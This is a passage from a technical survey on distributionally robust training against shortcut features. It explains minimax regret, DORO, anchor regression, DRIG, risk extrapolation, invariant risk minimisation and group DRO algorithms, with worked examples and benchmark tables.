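The last row of the table is minimax regret. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define the regret of a predictor as its loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor in the model class $\mathcal{F}$ achieves on the same distribution:

$$\text{Regret}_Q(g) = R_Q(g) - \inf_{g' \in \mathcal{F}} R_Q(g')$$

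The motivating example has two distributions. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. We must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of both means, under squared error.

| Estimate | Loss, constant value | Loss, coin toss | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The two distributions have true means of 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a better compromise than 0.6. DRO chooses 0.6 because the distribution with mean 0.5 is a coin toss, whose randomness adds 0.25 to the loss of any estimate and makes it the worst case. Minimising worst-case regret removes this constant and chooses 0.3.

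Other work supports the concern about noise. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) notes that the noisiest environment can dominate the worst-case squared error. It also proves that the largest regret over all mixtures of the environments, like the largest loss, always occurs in a single environment. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) notes that groups can differ in their lowest achievable loss because some have more measurements. For Wasserstein balls, *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) shows that noise unrelated to the inputs can lead DRO to a poor decision, even though it cancels out of the regret.

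Yet in the shortcut example, regret gives the largest weight on $X_2$ in both columns. This happens because "noise" can refer to two quantities. In the second environment, the noise in the equation for $Y$ has variance 20, but the variance that remains after predicting $Y$ as well as possible from all the inputs, including the shortcut, is only 0.95. Regret subtracts the latter, so the causal predictor, which doesn't use the shortcut, has a regret of about 19 in that environment.

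Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, describe the same property in a more favourable light. For squared error, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - g(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h_0(X) - g(X))^2] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

where $h_0(X)$ is the average label for a given input. If the model class contains $h_0$, regret removes the second part, so minimising the worst regret means getting as close as possible to $h_0$ on every distribution. Hastings and colleagues propose an equivalent objective that avoids training a separate model for each group. This is a sensible aim if $h_0$ is the same function everywhere and only the noise differs. With a shortcut, $h_0$ itself changes between environments, and where the shortcut works it is a function that uses it.

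Agarwal and Zhang give an example that shows the same weakness. One model has a loss of 0 on the first distribution and 1 on the second, much as a model that relies on a shortcut would. A second model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9. A third has a loss of slightly more than 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.4 on the second. DRO chooses the third model. Minimax regret compares each model's loss on the first distribution with the first model's loss of 0, so it chooses the second model, whose loss there is slightly lower than the third's. Agarwal and Zhang consider DRO's choice better.

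In the usual version of group DRO for classification, minimax regret is the same as DRO, because all the examples in a group have the same label. A model that always predicts that label has zero loss on the group, or arbitrarily close to zero with cross-entropy, so the baseline is zero for every group.

### Mislabelled examples and outliers

Wrong labels are another form of unequal noise. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how such outliers affect robust training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending with 5,049 training examples. Models trained with CVaR or a chi-squared ball were less accurate than those trained with ERM, both on average and on the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy fluctuated during training.

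The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. Both robust methods were stable and accurate on the remaining data. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM's performance dropped only slightly, but the robust methods became inaccurate and unstable again. This is good evidence that outliers cause much of the instability and inaccuracy. However, the 1,000 removed examples may not all have been outliers, since valid but unusual examples can also have a high loss.

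Their remedy, DORO, ignores a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data before taking the worst case:

$$\min_\theta \; \inf_{P'} \Big\{ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}(P')} R_Q(\theta) \;:\; P = (1-\epsilon)\,P' + \epsilon\,\tilde{P} \text{ for some } \tilde{P} \Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}(P')$ is the uncertainty set around the remaining data. In practice, each training step sorts the losses in a batch, discards the highest fraction $\epsilon$, and applies CVaR or the chi-squared ball to the rest. The method improved accuracy and stability on COMPAS and needs no group labels for training.

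DORO discards examples by their loss, so it can discard exceptions to a shortcut as well as wrong labels. In the bird example with $\epsilon = 0.05$, it would discard all 50 photographs that the background rule gets wrong, and that rule would appear perfect. The shape rule gets 100 photographs wrong, and 50 of those would remain. A small $\epsilon$ avoids this, but Zhai and colleagues' guarantee requires $\epsilon$ to be at least as large as the true share of outliers. If wrong labels are as common as exceptions, an $\epsilon$ that large is also enough to discard every exception.

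Labelling mistakes may also be unevenly spread across groups. Jo and colleagues studied label errors that occur only in minority groups, and found that an existing method for correcting noisy labels then performed considerably worse, even when the overall share of wrong labels was moderate.

### A checklist for an uncertainty set

One can check the set against the conditions in the theorems before relying on worst-case training to remove a shortcut. The last column applies these conditions to group DRO with the four groups of bird photographs.

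| Condition | What to check | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut fails completely somewhere | At least one distribution in the set makes the shortcut uninformative about whatever the reliable features leave unexplained | Holds, because equal group weights separate bird from background |
| All shortcuts fail together | The same distribution removes every known shortcut | Fails if another cue, such as a date stamp, also predicts the bird |
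| The label's mechanism is fixed | The reliable features predict the label in the same way throughout the set | Holds if shapes are equally clear against both backgrounds |
| Noise does not hide the failure | The noise is equal, or highest where the shortcut fails, or one can estimate and subtract it | Doubtful if labels contain errors, which gather in the small groups |
| The model can use the reliable features | The model class contains the function that predicts from them | Plausible for a large image network |
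| The real shift lies inside the set | Conditions in use resemble some distribution in the set | Fails if new species or new kinds of background appear |

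## Covering shifts that the training data do not show

Group DRO covers only mixtures of the groups or environments it receives, so it cannot expose a shortcut that works in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues built a standard example from red and green handwritten digits. The label indicates whether a digit is below five, but they flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a rule based on shape has an error of 25% in every environment. A rule based on colour has a lower error in both training environments but fails in the test environment.

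| Environment | Error of the colour rule | Error of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 10% | 25% |
| Second training environment | 20% | 25% |
| Test environment | 90% | 25% |

The colour rule has an error between 10% and 20% in every mixture of the training environments, so group DRO selects it. When Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) trained networks on this task in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy in training and 22.3% in the test, not much better than ERM's 17.1%.

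The training data do contain a hint, because the colour rule's error doubles from one environment to the other while the shape rule's stays the same. Group DRO interpolates between the environments, but extrapolating beyond them requires assuming that whatever varied a little in training may vary much more in use.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, a method by Rothenhäusler and colleagues that Bühlmann reviews, applies this idea to linear models. It needs an observed source of variation $A$, such as the hospital or the time period, which may influence the other variables but which none of them influences. Write $r_b = Y - X^\top b$ for the residual, the error left by a predictor with coefficients $b$, and $P_A$ for the part of it that a linear function of $A$ can predict. The method minimises

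$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_b - P_A r_b)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r_b)^2\big]$$

If the residual differs systematically between hospitals, the model relies on something that changes from one to another. A $\gamma$ above 1 increases the penalty on these differences.

This penalised loss is exactly equal to a worst-case loss. In the model, $A$ enters the structural equations through a linear term $MA$. The uncertainty set replaces that term with any shift $M\delta$ that is uncorrelated with the noise and satisfies

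$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] \preceq \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$$

where $\preceq$ means "no larger in any direction". The shifts act along the same directions as the anchor did in training, but can be $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large.

Take a single input with $X = A + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = 2X + \varepsilon_Y$, where $A$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both noise terms have variance 1, and a hidden common cause gives them a correlation of 0.5. The causal coefficient is 2. A larger coefficient uses $X$ to predict some of the noise in $Y$, which works only while the hidden cause accounts for much of the variation in $X$. The worst-case loss is

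$$(1+\gamma)(b-2)^2 - (b-2) + 1$$

and the best coefficient is $2 + \frac{1}{2(1+\gamma)}$.

| $\gamma$ | Best coefficient | Equivalent method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | Regression that adjusts for the anchor |
| 1 | 2.25 | Ordinary least squares |
| 9 | 2.05 | Protection against shifts three times as large |
| Tends to infinity | 2.00 | Two-stage least squares, the usual instrumental-variable method |

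The limit is the causal solution if the anchor acts only on the inputs and shifts them in enough independent directions. If the anchor also acts on the label or on hidden causes, the data no longer determine the causal coefficients, but the worst-case guarantee still holds. Bühlmann also gives a way to choose $\gamma$ when all variables are normally distributed. The objective is then a quantile of the expected squared error given the anchor, and $\gamma = 3.84$ gives the 95% quantile.

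### Interventions that change more than the mean

Anchor regression uses only differences in averages. If an environment makes an input more variable but leaves its mean alone, $P_A r_b$ is zero and the method reduces to least squares, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a more general method called DRIG, short for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. It compares each environment with a reference environment, numbered 0, in which the interventions are weakest:

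$$R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big), \qquad \omega_e \ge 0, \quad \sum_e \omega_e = 1$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the objective is least squares on the pooled data. With two equally weighted environments and $\gamma = 5$, it equals $2.5 R_1 - 1.5 R_0$. The weight on the reference environment is negative, so no mixture of the environments gives this objective.

Let $S_e$ be the matrix of second moments of the noise in environment $e$, which reflects both its mean and its variance. DRIG minimises the largest loss over all test distributions whose noise $v$ satisfies

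$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq S_0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e (S_e - S_0)$$

Anchor regression is the special case in which environments differ only in their means.

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with the same equation for $Y$ and the same correlated noise as above. Nothing disturbs $X$ in the reference environment. In the other environment, an intervention adds a normal variable with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to $X$. The table gives the losses that follow from these equations. In the last column, the second moment of the intervention is ten times as large as in training.

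| Method | Coefficient | No intervention | As in training | Ten times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference only | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.88 |
| Least squares, pooled data | 2.31 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| DRIG, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Causal coefficient | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

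Group DRO does best when the intervention is as strong as in training, but it has no parameter for protecting against stronger ones. DRIG is slightly less accurate at the training strength, but its accuracy falls much less under the strong intervention. With $\gamma = 20$, which matches the strong intervention exactly, its loss is 0.98, slightly below the causal predictor's.

These guarantees require a linear model whose coefficients are the same in every environment. They also require a reference environment, although Shen and colleagues relax that condition. As $\gamma$ grows, DRIG approaches the causal coefficients if the interventions affect every input but not the label $Y$ or the hidden causes. Otherwise it may approach different coefficients. If the interventions also affect $Y$, the causal predictor's loss is no longer constant, and DRIG can outperform it. The user still has to choose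 $\gamma$, like the radius of a ball, using knowledge of the task or some data from the new environment.

### From linear to nonlinear models

Photographs and gene measurements rarely fit a linear model. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, assume that the equations become linear after some unknown transformation of the inputs. Their method, CIRRL, has two steps:

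1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the inputs to a few numbers and reconstructs them, while encouraging the compressed values to follow a normal distribution in each environment.
2. Apply DRIG to the compressed values.

The autoencoder only has to recover the true underlying variables up to an affine map, meaning a linear mixing plus a constant, because the linear model in the second step can undo the mixing. Under this assumption, the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case loss of any function with a finite mean square, linear or not. The theorem also requires the noise and shifts to have elliptical distributions, such as the normal, and the shifts' average effect on the label to pass through the underlying variables.

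Sola and colleagues tested CIRRL on single-cell data by predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. They trained on data from 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten kinds of gene intervention, then tested on interventions on other genes. CIRRL generally had a lower error than ERM and invariant risk minimisation, especially with a large $\gamma$, and its performance levelled off once $\gamma$ passed 10. These results are encouraging for measurements of a few variables. The main difficulty with photographs is the assumption that an autoencoder recovers the bird and the background up to a linear mixing.

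### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues extrapolate without modelling the noise at all. Group DRO never gives an environment a negative weight. Risk extrapolation lets each weight $\lambda_e$ fall to $-k$ for some $k > 0$, as long as the weights still add up to 1. The largest weighted sum then gives $-k$ to every environment except the worst, which gets the rest. With $m$ environments, that is $1 + (m-1)k$, and rearranging the terms gives

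$$\max_{\lambda} \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(\theta) = \max_e R_e(\theta) + k \sum_e \Big( \max_{e'} R_{e'}(\theta) - R_e(\theta) \Big)$$

With $k = 0$ this is group DRO. The extra term adds up the gaps between the worst loss and the others, so a large $k$ forces the losses to be nearly equal. The objective can improve when the loss in the easiest environment rises.

For the coloured digits, the colour rule scores $0.2 + 0.1k$ and the shape rule scores 0.25 whatever the value of $k$, so the shape rule has the lower score when $k$ exceeds 0.5. With $k = 7$ the weights are 8 and −7, and the colour rule's error is $8 \times 0.2 - 7 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, the same as its error in the test environment. Here the weighted combination is a real distribution. In other problems negative weights can produce negative probabilities, and the objective then also guards against "distributions" that cannot exist.

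In practice, Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more stable to penalise the variance of the losses:

$$\sum_e R_e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

This version reached 68.7% on the coloured digits' test environment, compared with 73.0% for a network given the digits in grey. The training settings came from earlier work that chose them using the test environment, so 68.7% is achievable with good settings but is not an estimate of what a user would get without test data.

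Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal losses can identify the causes of the label in a linear model. Suppose the environments include three interventions on each input, which fix it at different values. A non-causal predictor's loss is a quadratic function of the fixed value, and a quadratic takes the same value at most twice, so only the causal coefficients can give equal losses in all three environments. The theorem assumes that the inputs include every cause of the label, that no intervention acts on the label directly, and that the label is equally noisy in every environment.

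### Why equal losses can be the wrong target

Risk extrapolation does badly when noise differs between environments, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier model with two environments, the causal predictor has unequal losses, 10 and 20. The only linear predictor with equal losses is the shortcut $X_2$, whose loss is 1 in both, so risk extrapolation with a large penalty selects it.

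The variance penalty can favour a rule based on a spurious feature even if the label depends on the reliable features in the same way everywhere. In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) flipped the labels of some coloured digits more often than those of others. When every environment had the same mix of digits, the penalty was zero for a rule based on the digit and positive for one based on colour. When one environment had more of the digits with frequently flipped labels, the penalty was almost three times as high for the digit rule as for the colour rule.

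Wong and colleagues correct for the mix. Let $z$ be the reliable features and $p_i(z)$ their density in environment $i$. They weight each example in environment $i$ by $p_j(z)$, do the reverse in environment $j$, and penalise the difference between the two weighted losses. For a predictor $f$ that uses only $z$, both are equal to

$$\int p_i(z)\, p_j(z)\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(z), Y) \mid z]\, dz$$

so the penalty is zero even if one environment is harder. On images with a different mix of digits in each environment, this raised test accuracy from 58.2% for the variance penalty to 74.7%, with settings chosen on validation data from the test environment. The difficulty is that nobody knows the reliable features in advance. The method alternates between estimating their densities and training the predictor, with no guarantee that this converges.

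### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation compares the best classifiers in each environment instead of the losses. It splits the model into a feature map $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that predicts from the features:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

If the label and the two cues in the digit task each take the value 1 or −1, and the loss is squared error, the best prediction from colour alone is ±0.8 in the first environment and ±0.6 in the second, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both. The best prediction from shape alone is ±0.5 in each environment, so the same classifier is optimal in both. Extra label noise can raise the loss without changing the best classifier, so it need not affect this comparison.

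Each candidate $\Phi$ requires solving a separate training problem in every environment, which is impractical for a neural network. The version that people use, called IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by $w = 1$ and penalises the slope of the loss at that point:

$$\min_{\varphi} \; \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\varphi) + \lambda \Big( \tfrac{d}{dw} R_e(w\varphi) \Big|_{w=1} \Big)^2 \Big]$$

The penalty is zero if no rescaling of the predictions would lower the loss in any environment.

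Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this condition is weaker than the original one. In their example, two binary cues, shape and colour, indicate a label of 1 or −1. Shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. When both cues indicate 1, the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape indicates 1 and colour indicates −1, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. A predictor that separates these cases violates the original condition because the averages differ between environments. However, predictions of 0.96 for the first case and 0.29 for the second satisfy the weaker condition, because their errors balance so that multiplying both predictions by the same factor would not improve them in either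 environment.

The table gives the losses (half the squared error) in training and in a test environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time.

| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors follow shape when they must give a yes-or-no answer, so the problem is their confidence. The linear version relies on colour more than ERM does. Adding environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time doesn't help, because the same predictor satisfies the condition in all of them and still has the lowest training loss. With neural networks on real digit images, the failure was milder, and IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

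### Too few environments

The original condition can also fail. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model with reliable features and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies across environments. All the features are normally distributed, with means that depend on the label. If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features, invariant risk minimisation with a linear feature map discards the environmental ones only when there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, a predictor that uses the environmental features satisfies the condition and has a lower loss than one that uses only the reliable features.

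An example with two shortcuts and two environments shows why. Suppose the background has a mean of ±3 in the first environment and ±1 in the second, while the date stamp has a mean of ±1 in the first and ±3 in the second. The signs depend on the bird, and all the noise is independent with variance 1. The best weight for each shortcut alone differs between the environments, but their sum has a mean of ±4 and a variance of 2 in both, so its best weight is the same. The method therefore uses the sum as a stable feature, and it fails badly if both shortcuts reverse. Each new environment rules out one such combination, but a photograph may contain far more environmental features than there are environments available.

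For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that passes the penalised test almost perfectly but still fails. They centre a ball on the typical environmental features of each training environment. The predictor ignores these features inside the balls and uses them as ERM would outside. With 1,000 environmental features and a radius 22% larger than the typical distance from the centre, at most about three training examples in 100 trillion fall outside the balls, so they barely affect the penalty. But nearly every example from a sufficiently different environment falls outside, and if the correlations reverse strongly enough there, the error can exceed 97%. Similar results hold for risk extrapolation.

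The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the feature map memorise them. Still, the theorem shows that a near-zero penalty on the training environments is weak evidence about how a predictor will perform in a distant one.

### When the data only partly determine the worst case

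Anchor regression and DRIG avoid some of these problems by guaranteeing robustness only to shifts along directions that varied in training. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study what any method can achieve when new shifts occur in other directions. They assume a linear model, $Y = \beta^{*\top} X + \xi$, in which environments shift $X$ but not the noise $\xi$, which may be correlated with $X$. The training data determine $\beta^*$ only along the directions in which $X$ shifted. Many models therefore fit the data equally well but imply different worst cases, which is called partial identification.

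Kostin and colleagues take the largest worst-case loss over all the models that fit. Let $\beta^S$ be the known part of $\beta^*$, and let $C$ be an assumed upper limit on the length of $\beta^*$, so that its unknown part has a length of at most $C_{\ker} = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta^S\|^2}$. The columns of $R$ are the new shift directions, $\gamma'$ is the strength of the new shifts, and $\gamma M$ bounds the shifts in familiar directions. The loss to minimise is

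$$\gamma' \big( C_{\ker} + \|R^\top b\| \big)^2 + \gamma\, (\beta^S - b)^\top M (\beta^S - b) + R_0(b)$$

where $R_0(b)$ is the loss in an unshifted reference environment. Suppose one input never shifted in training, and its causal coefficient could be anything from −1 to 1. A model that gives it a weight of 0.5 may be wrong by as much as 1.5, while a model that ignores it is wrong by at most 1. A shift in that input multiplies the mistake, so the first term grows as $2.25\gamma'$ for one model and $\gamma'$ for the other.

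Once $\gamma'$ passes a threshold, the best model gives no weight to the new directions. Its worst-case loss still grows in proportion to $\gamma'$, so no algorithm can fully protect against arbitrarily strong shifts in those directions. For weaker shifts, the best model uses them partially, and anchor regression is optimal only as $\gamma'$ approaches zero. Shortcuts that held steady in every training environment and reliable features that happened not to shift are both among these unseen directions. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two, so guarding against every strong new shift means giving up both.

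Kostin and colleagues tested this on 28 prediction problems from gene-expression data, each with one target gene and three inputs. They trained on undisturbed cells plus cells with one input gene knocked out. When the test data came from the same knockout, anchor regression and DRIG did best. As the share of test cells with other knockouts increased, both did increasingly worse than the method that allows for unseen directions.

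## Training a neural network on its worst group

Once the groups are chosen, group DRO needs an algorithm to minimise the highest group loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the basic method, which is to compute every group's loss, take a gradient step on the group with the highest loss, and repeat. An algorithm from 2019 also picked the worst group at every step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and designed a smoother one, which most later work on group DRO uses.

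### The algorithm, line by line

Since the loss of the worst group equals the largest weighted average $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$ of the $m$ group losses, training can alternate between lowering this weighted loss by changing the model and raising it by changing the weights. Each weight starts at $1/m$, and each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
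2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of the model's loss on that example: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x,y)\big)$.
3. Renormalise by dividing every weight by the sum of the weights.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x,y)$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the model change. The second line is a form of gradient ascent on the weighted loss, because it moves weight towards groups with high losses. Multiplying by an exponential, which is always positive, keeps the weights from becoming negative, and renormalising makes them add up to 1 again.

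A full-batch version is easier to follow. It updates all the group weights at once, using each group's average loss. Suppose a model that relies on the background has the losses in the table, and the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.5. The first update multiplies the weight of landbirds on water by $e^{0.6}$, or 1.82, and the weight of landbirds on land by $e^{0.05}$, or 1.05.

| Group | Loss | Initial weight | After one update | After ten updates |
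|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Landbirds on water | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Weighted loss | | 0.58 | 0.69 | 1.14 |

The last column assumes that the losses stay the same for all ten updates. The weighted loss then approaches 1.2, the loss of the worst group. In real training the model improves on the groups with high weights, so the losses change too.

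The weights depend on all past losses, because repeated multiplication adds the exponents. Suppose that after the tenth update the loss on landbirds on water falls to 0.6, while the loss on waterbirds on land stays at 0.9. Waterbirds on land are now the worst group, but their weight takes ten more updates to equal that of landbirds on water. This delay prevents the sudden switches that come from training only on the current worst group.

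In practice, researchers use batches of examples. The version in *CTC-DRO* (2025), which applies group DRO to speech recognition in different languages, averages each group's losses within a batch before updating the weights. Sagawa and colleagues report that their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data, because computing the losses and gradients takes most of the time.

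### What the convergence bound covers

Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable value after $T$ steps. Sagawa and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le 2m \sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\big)}{T}}$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the length of the parameter vector, the length of the gradient and the loss. If all three are 1, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 after about 153,000 steps with four groups, and after about 788,000 steps with eight. Halving the error takes four times as many steps.

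The proof requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which is true for a linear model trained with cross-entropy but not for a neural network. The bound also applies to the parameters averaged over all the steps, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one.

Even for linear models, the proof also assumes that each step draws a new example from the group's distribution. A real training set might contain only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. The algorithm reuses these many times, so the bound applies to the loss on those 56 pictures and not on new ones.

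### Algorithms that need fewer examples

The bound implies that group DRO needs on the order of $m^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, reduce this to $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$, an improvement by a factor of about 2,000 with $m$ = 2,048 groups. This is close to the best possible, since *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) proves that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

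The saving comes from choosing the groups differently. The original algorithm picks groups uniformly, so it must multiply each loss by $m$ to estimate the whole weighted sum, which makes the estimate noisy. Once the weights reach the values in the last column of the table, half of its draws also come from groups whose gradients barely affect the update.

Zhang and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first draws an example from every group at each step, and the second draws a single example from a group chosen according to the current weights. Because the second method provides the loss of only one group at a time, its weight update comes from research on the multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payoffs.

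*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows the number of examples to vary from step to step, for instance when human reviewers can label only a limited number of posts a day. Its algorithm picks one group according to the weights and the others at random. It reaches the same rate without fixing the length of training in advance.

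Training may need fewer examples if only some of the groups are difficult. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) considers problems in which at most $\beta$ groups have large losses under any given model. The number of examples needed to tell the groups apart then depends mainly on $\beta$ instead of the total number of groups $m$, because the algorithm can stop sampling the others.

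For a fixed training set, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, occasionally compute the exact gradient over all the examples and use it to correct the noisy gradients in between. The amount of computation is of order

$$\frac{m \sqrt{\bar{n} \log m}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of examples per group. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$ matters when one wants a precise solution. For a dataset the size of Waterbirds and an error of 0.001, ignoring constants, this comes to about 163,000 operations, compared with 5.5 million for a method of order $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$.

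All these results are for convex problems. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves convergence for a non-convex problem, but only for a single neuron. No comparable guarantee in this line of work covers the kind of network people train on photographs.

### When every group has zero loss

A large network can fit every training example, including the exceptions to a shortcut. The average loss is then close to zero, and so is the loss of every group. Since $R(\theta) = \sum_g p_g R_g(\theta)$ and no loss is negative,

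$$R_g(\theta) \le \frac{R(\theta)}{p_g}$$

If the average training loss on Waterbirds is 0.0001, the average loss on the 56 waterbirds on land can't exceed 0.009. A network that is almost optimal for ERM is therefore also almost optimal for group DRO, and the worst-case objective does little to change it.

Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2019 with two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The table gives accuracy on the worst group under three kinds of regularisation (measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely).

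| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
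| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, both methods classified almost every training example correctly. Their worst-group test accuracy was the same on CelebA, at 41.1%, and differed by less than one point on MultiNLI. The problem was that the networks had fitted the rare training examples in ways that did not carry over to new ones, not that they had failed to minimise the training loss.

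Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly, but Waterbirds is an exception. Both methods fitted its training data perfectly, yet group DRO scored 17 points higher than ERM. Two networks can classify every training picture the same way and still differ on new ones, so the group weights can influence which network training produces. They evidently did here, even after 300 passes through the data.

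### Forcing a trade-off

A weight penalty adds $\lambda \|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters. The usual value of $\lambda$ for this image network is 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, so that the network could no longer fit every example. For early stopping, they trained the image network for one pass through the training data, down from 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and BERT for three passes instead of 20.

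When a model has to make some mistakes, ERM leaves errors in the rare groups because they barely affect the average loss. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group instead, so it keeps training accuracy high in the rare groups, and with strong regularisation most of that accuracy carries over to the test data.

Without group DRO, regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. The benefit therefore comes from combining regularisation with group DRO. With the strong penalty, group DRO's average accuracy was modestly lower than ERM's on CelebA (93.5% compared with 95.8%) and slightly higher on Waterbirds.

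The right kind of regularisation depends on the model. Weight penalties between 0.01 and 10 did not help BERT, which benefited only from early stopping. Tuning also depends on suitable validation data. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be harder and noisier if the validation data are as unbalanced as the training data.

### Adjusting for group size

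Even with a strong penalty, small groups lose more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Equalising the training losses would therefore leave the test losses unequal.

Sagawa and colleagues correct for this with the size-dependent term that PG-DRO later adopted:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \Big\{ \hat{R}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

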